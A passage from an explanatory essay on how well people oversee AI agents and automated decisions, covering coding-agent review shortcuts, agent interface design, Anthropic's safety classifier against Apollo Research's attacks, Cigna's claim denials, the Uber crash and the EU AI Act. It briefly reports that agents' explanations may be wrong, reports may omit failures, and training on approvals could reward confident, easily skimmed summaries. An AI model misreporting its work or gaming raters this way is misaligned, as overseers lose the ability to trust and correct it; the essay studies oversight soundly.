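- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects that they did not know well.

Relying on tests as a shortcut is risky, as the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment showed. Some developers knew that the method was only as good as the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Reviewers would then check the specification instead of the output, as they do with formal proof, but the guarantee would be much weaker because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

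The last shortcut comes from a lack of expertise. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A colleague who knew Go would probably have helped this person more than extra time with the code. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

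Time also limited review. Developers found the agents' code slow to understand because there was a lot of it and they had not written it. After each fix they asked for, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. At 12 minutes per review, code that needs three rounds of fixes would take four reviews, or 48 minutes.

Developers took more care when more depended on the result. One read and approved every line of code that other teams would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews don't show whether these adaptations are good ones, because nobody counted the errors each shortcut let through. The developers were also heavy users, mostly at well-funded companies, and may supervise agents better than most people do.

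A small survey suggests that developers want to make fewer but more meaningful decisions. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting a coding agent's freedom, surveyed 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, yet 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

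Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of agents for much of the difficulty of overseeing them. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. To supervise it properly, they would need to follow its plan, its reasoning, the tools it picks and the data it sends to them, all of which appear quickly and in different places. Even then, they may have no way to find out why the agent changed course. The agent's explanation may be wrong, and its report may leave out a failure. The interface therefore gives people more than they can process while leaving out evidence they need.

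This is a position paper, and Passi also worked on the interviews, so the two works are not independent evidence. But Anthropic's experience with its classifier weakly suggests that missing information matters. After Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that the classifier had missed, Anthropic improved it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

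A person looking at a permission prompt may lack the same context. For example, the command `git reset --hard` can destroy work that the user has not yet committed. The classifier's input now includes whether any such work exists. Anthropic did not test whether adding this information to the permission prompt would also help people, and it might not help someone who has stopped reading the prompts.

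Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later agents would become harder to supervise. This is a prediction, but it follows the same logic as the model of a rater with a partial view, in which training rewards whatever looks good to the rater.

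### When the organisation sets the terms

Claude Code's users can decide how carefully to check, but reviewers in a large organisation often can't, because someone else chooses their caseload and what appears on their screens.

The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If they don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files.

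At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each file would have taken 10,000 hours, or two months' work for about 30 full-time doctors. But extra time alone would have achieved little, since the doctors were not looking at the files. The imaginary reviewer with one minute and a short summary was in the same position, and needed both more time and the full log.

Cost probably explains why Cigna set up the work this way. According to former executives, an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the system, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so an ordinary review of each one would have cost more than it saved. The doctors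 also received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna disputes this account. It says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and never prevents treatment, because the review happens afterwards. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the software simply matches codes and is not AI or even an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated this last point in court.

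The case is relevant to AI even though the software is simple, because a person who signs off a computer's decisions without seeing the evidence can't catch its mistakes, whatever method the computer used. The dispute is about the claims that the system did not pay, so the 94% figure doesn't resolve the complaint about review.

If ProPublica's figures are right, they are enough to show that nobody could have reviewed these claims properly. But neither the figures nor the appeals show how many denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of his claim for a $350 vitamin D test and won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his records. Cigna could have estimated the error rate by asking doctors to read the full files for a random sample of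 denials.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal judge in California later dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not meet this requirement by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the patients' case was plausible, not on whether Cigna had done what they alleged. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a schedule in which the two sides would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

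The Uber crash in Tempe is a single case, but investigators examined it in detail. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact if she had been watching the road instead of her phone. So neither limited cognitive capacity nor missing information explains the failure.

The board also blamed Uber. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did, and it had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching automation that usually works. Drivers therefore had little reason to expect anyone to notice a lapse, either during the drive or afterward.

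A second person would probably have helped, but the investigation can't prove it, and in Skitka's flight task, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Because the investigation started from a crash, it also can't show how common phone use was among Uber's drivers. The job itself was probably at fault if many of them used their phones on uneventful trips, whereas this driver's own conduct would explain more if she was the only one. Uber could have found out before the crash by watching a random sample of its recordings.

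### Does using AI weaken the reviewer?

Using AI may also make reviewers less skilled. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they started using AI to find polyps and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

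The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, it would be a serious problem for oversight, because a doctor who depends on the AI to find polyps is less able to notice the ones it misses.

Critics pointed out that the workload and the patients also changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload could have left the doctors tired or rushed. The patients were also different, and some groups have more adenomas than others.

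One of the study's figures supports the critics. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures in which they did use AI, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Since this kind of AI usually raises detection, something else may have lowered it in procedures both with and without AI. Loss of skill could still have contributed, because the AI can't detect an adenoma unless the doctor steers the camera well enough to show it.

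Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the AI's marks, so they searched less actively when there were none. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the doctors the same recorded procedures before and after several months with AI, and tell them how hard to look. They could rule out changes in workload and patients by having centres start using AI at different times, in random order.

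### What the law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

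The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the power to reverse an output and stop the system, which would have helped the Polish employment advisors whose managers would not let them override the algorithm. The duty to remain aware of automation bias looks much weaker, because teaching Skitka's students about the bias helped only a little. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

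In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they ask people to do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

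Green's argument is strongest against policies that simply put a person in front of an algorithm's output. It is weaker against Article 14, which at least makes the provider responsible for building a system that people can oversee. How well people can judge also depends on the time and information they have. In the debate experiments, judges who had never read the story did well once debaters showed them the relevant quotations. An overseer with that kind of help might well meet the demands of Article 14, though no one could in 1.2 seconds without the file.

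Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review both. If companies had to meet the same standard, a doctor's signature or a 97% approval rate would not be enough. They would need to plant errors and count how many their reviewers catch, as Anthropic did, but with the people who will do the job and under their actual working conditions.
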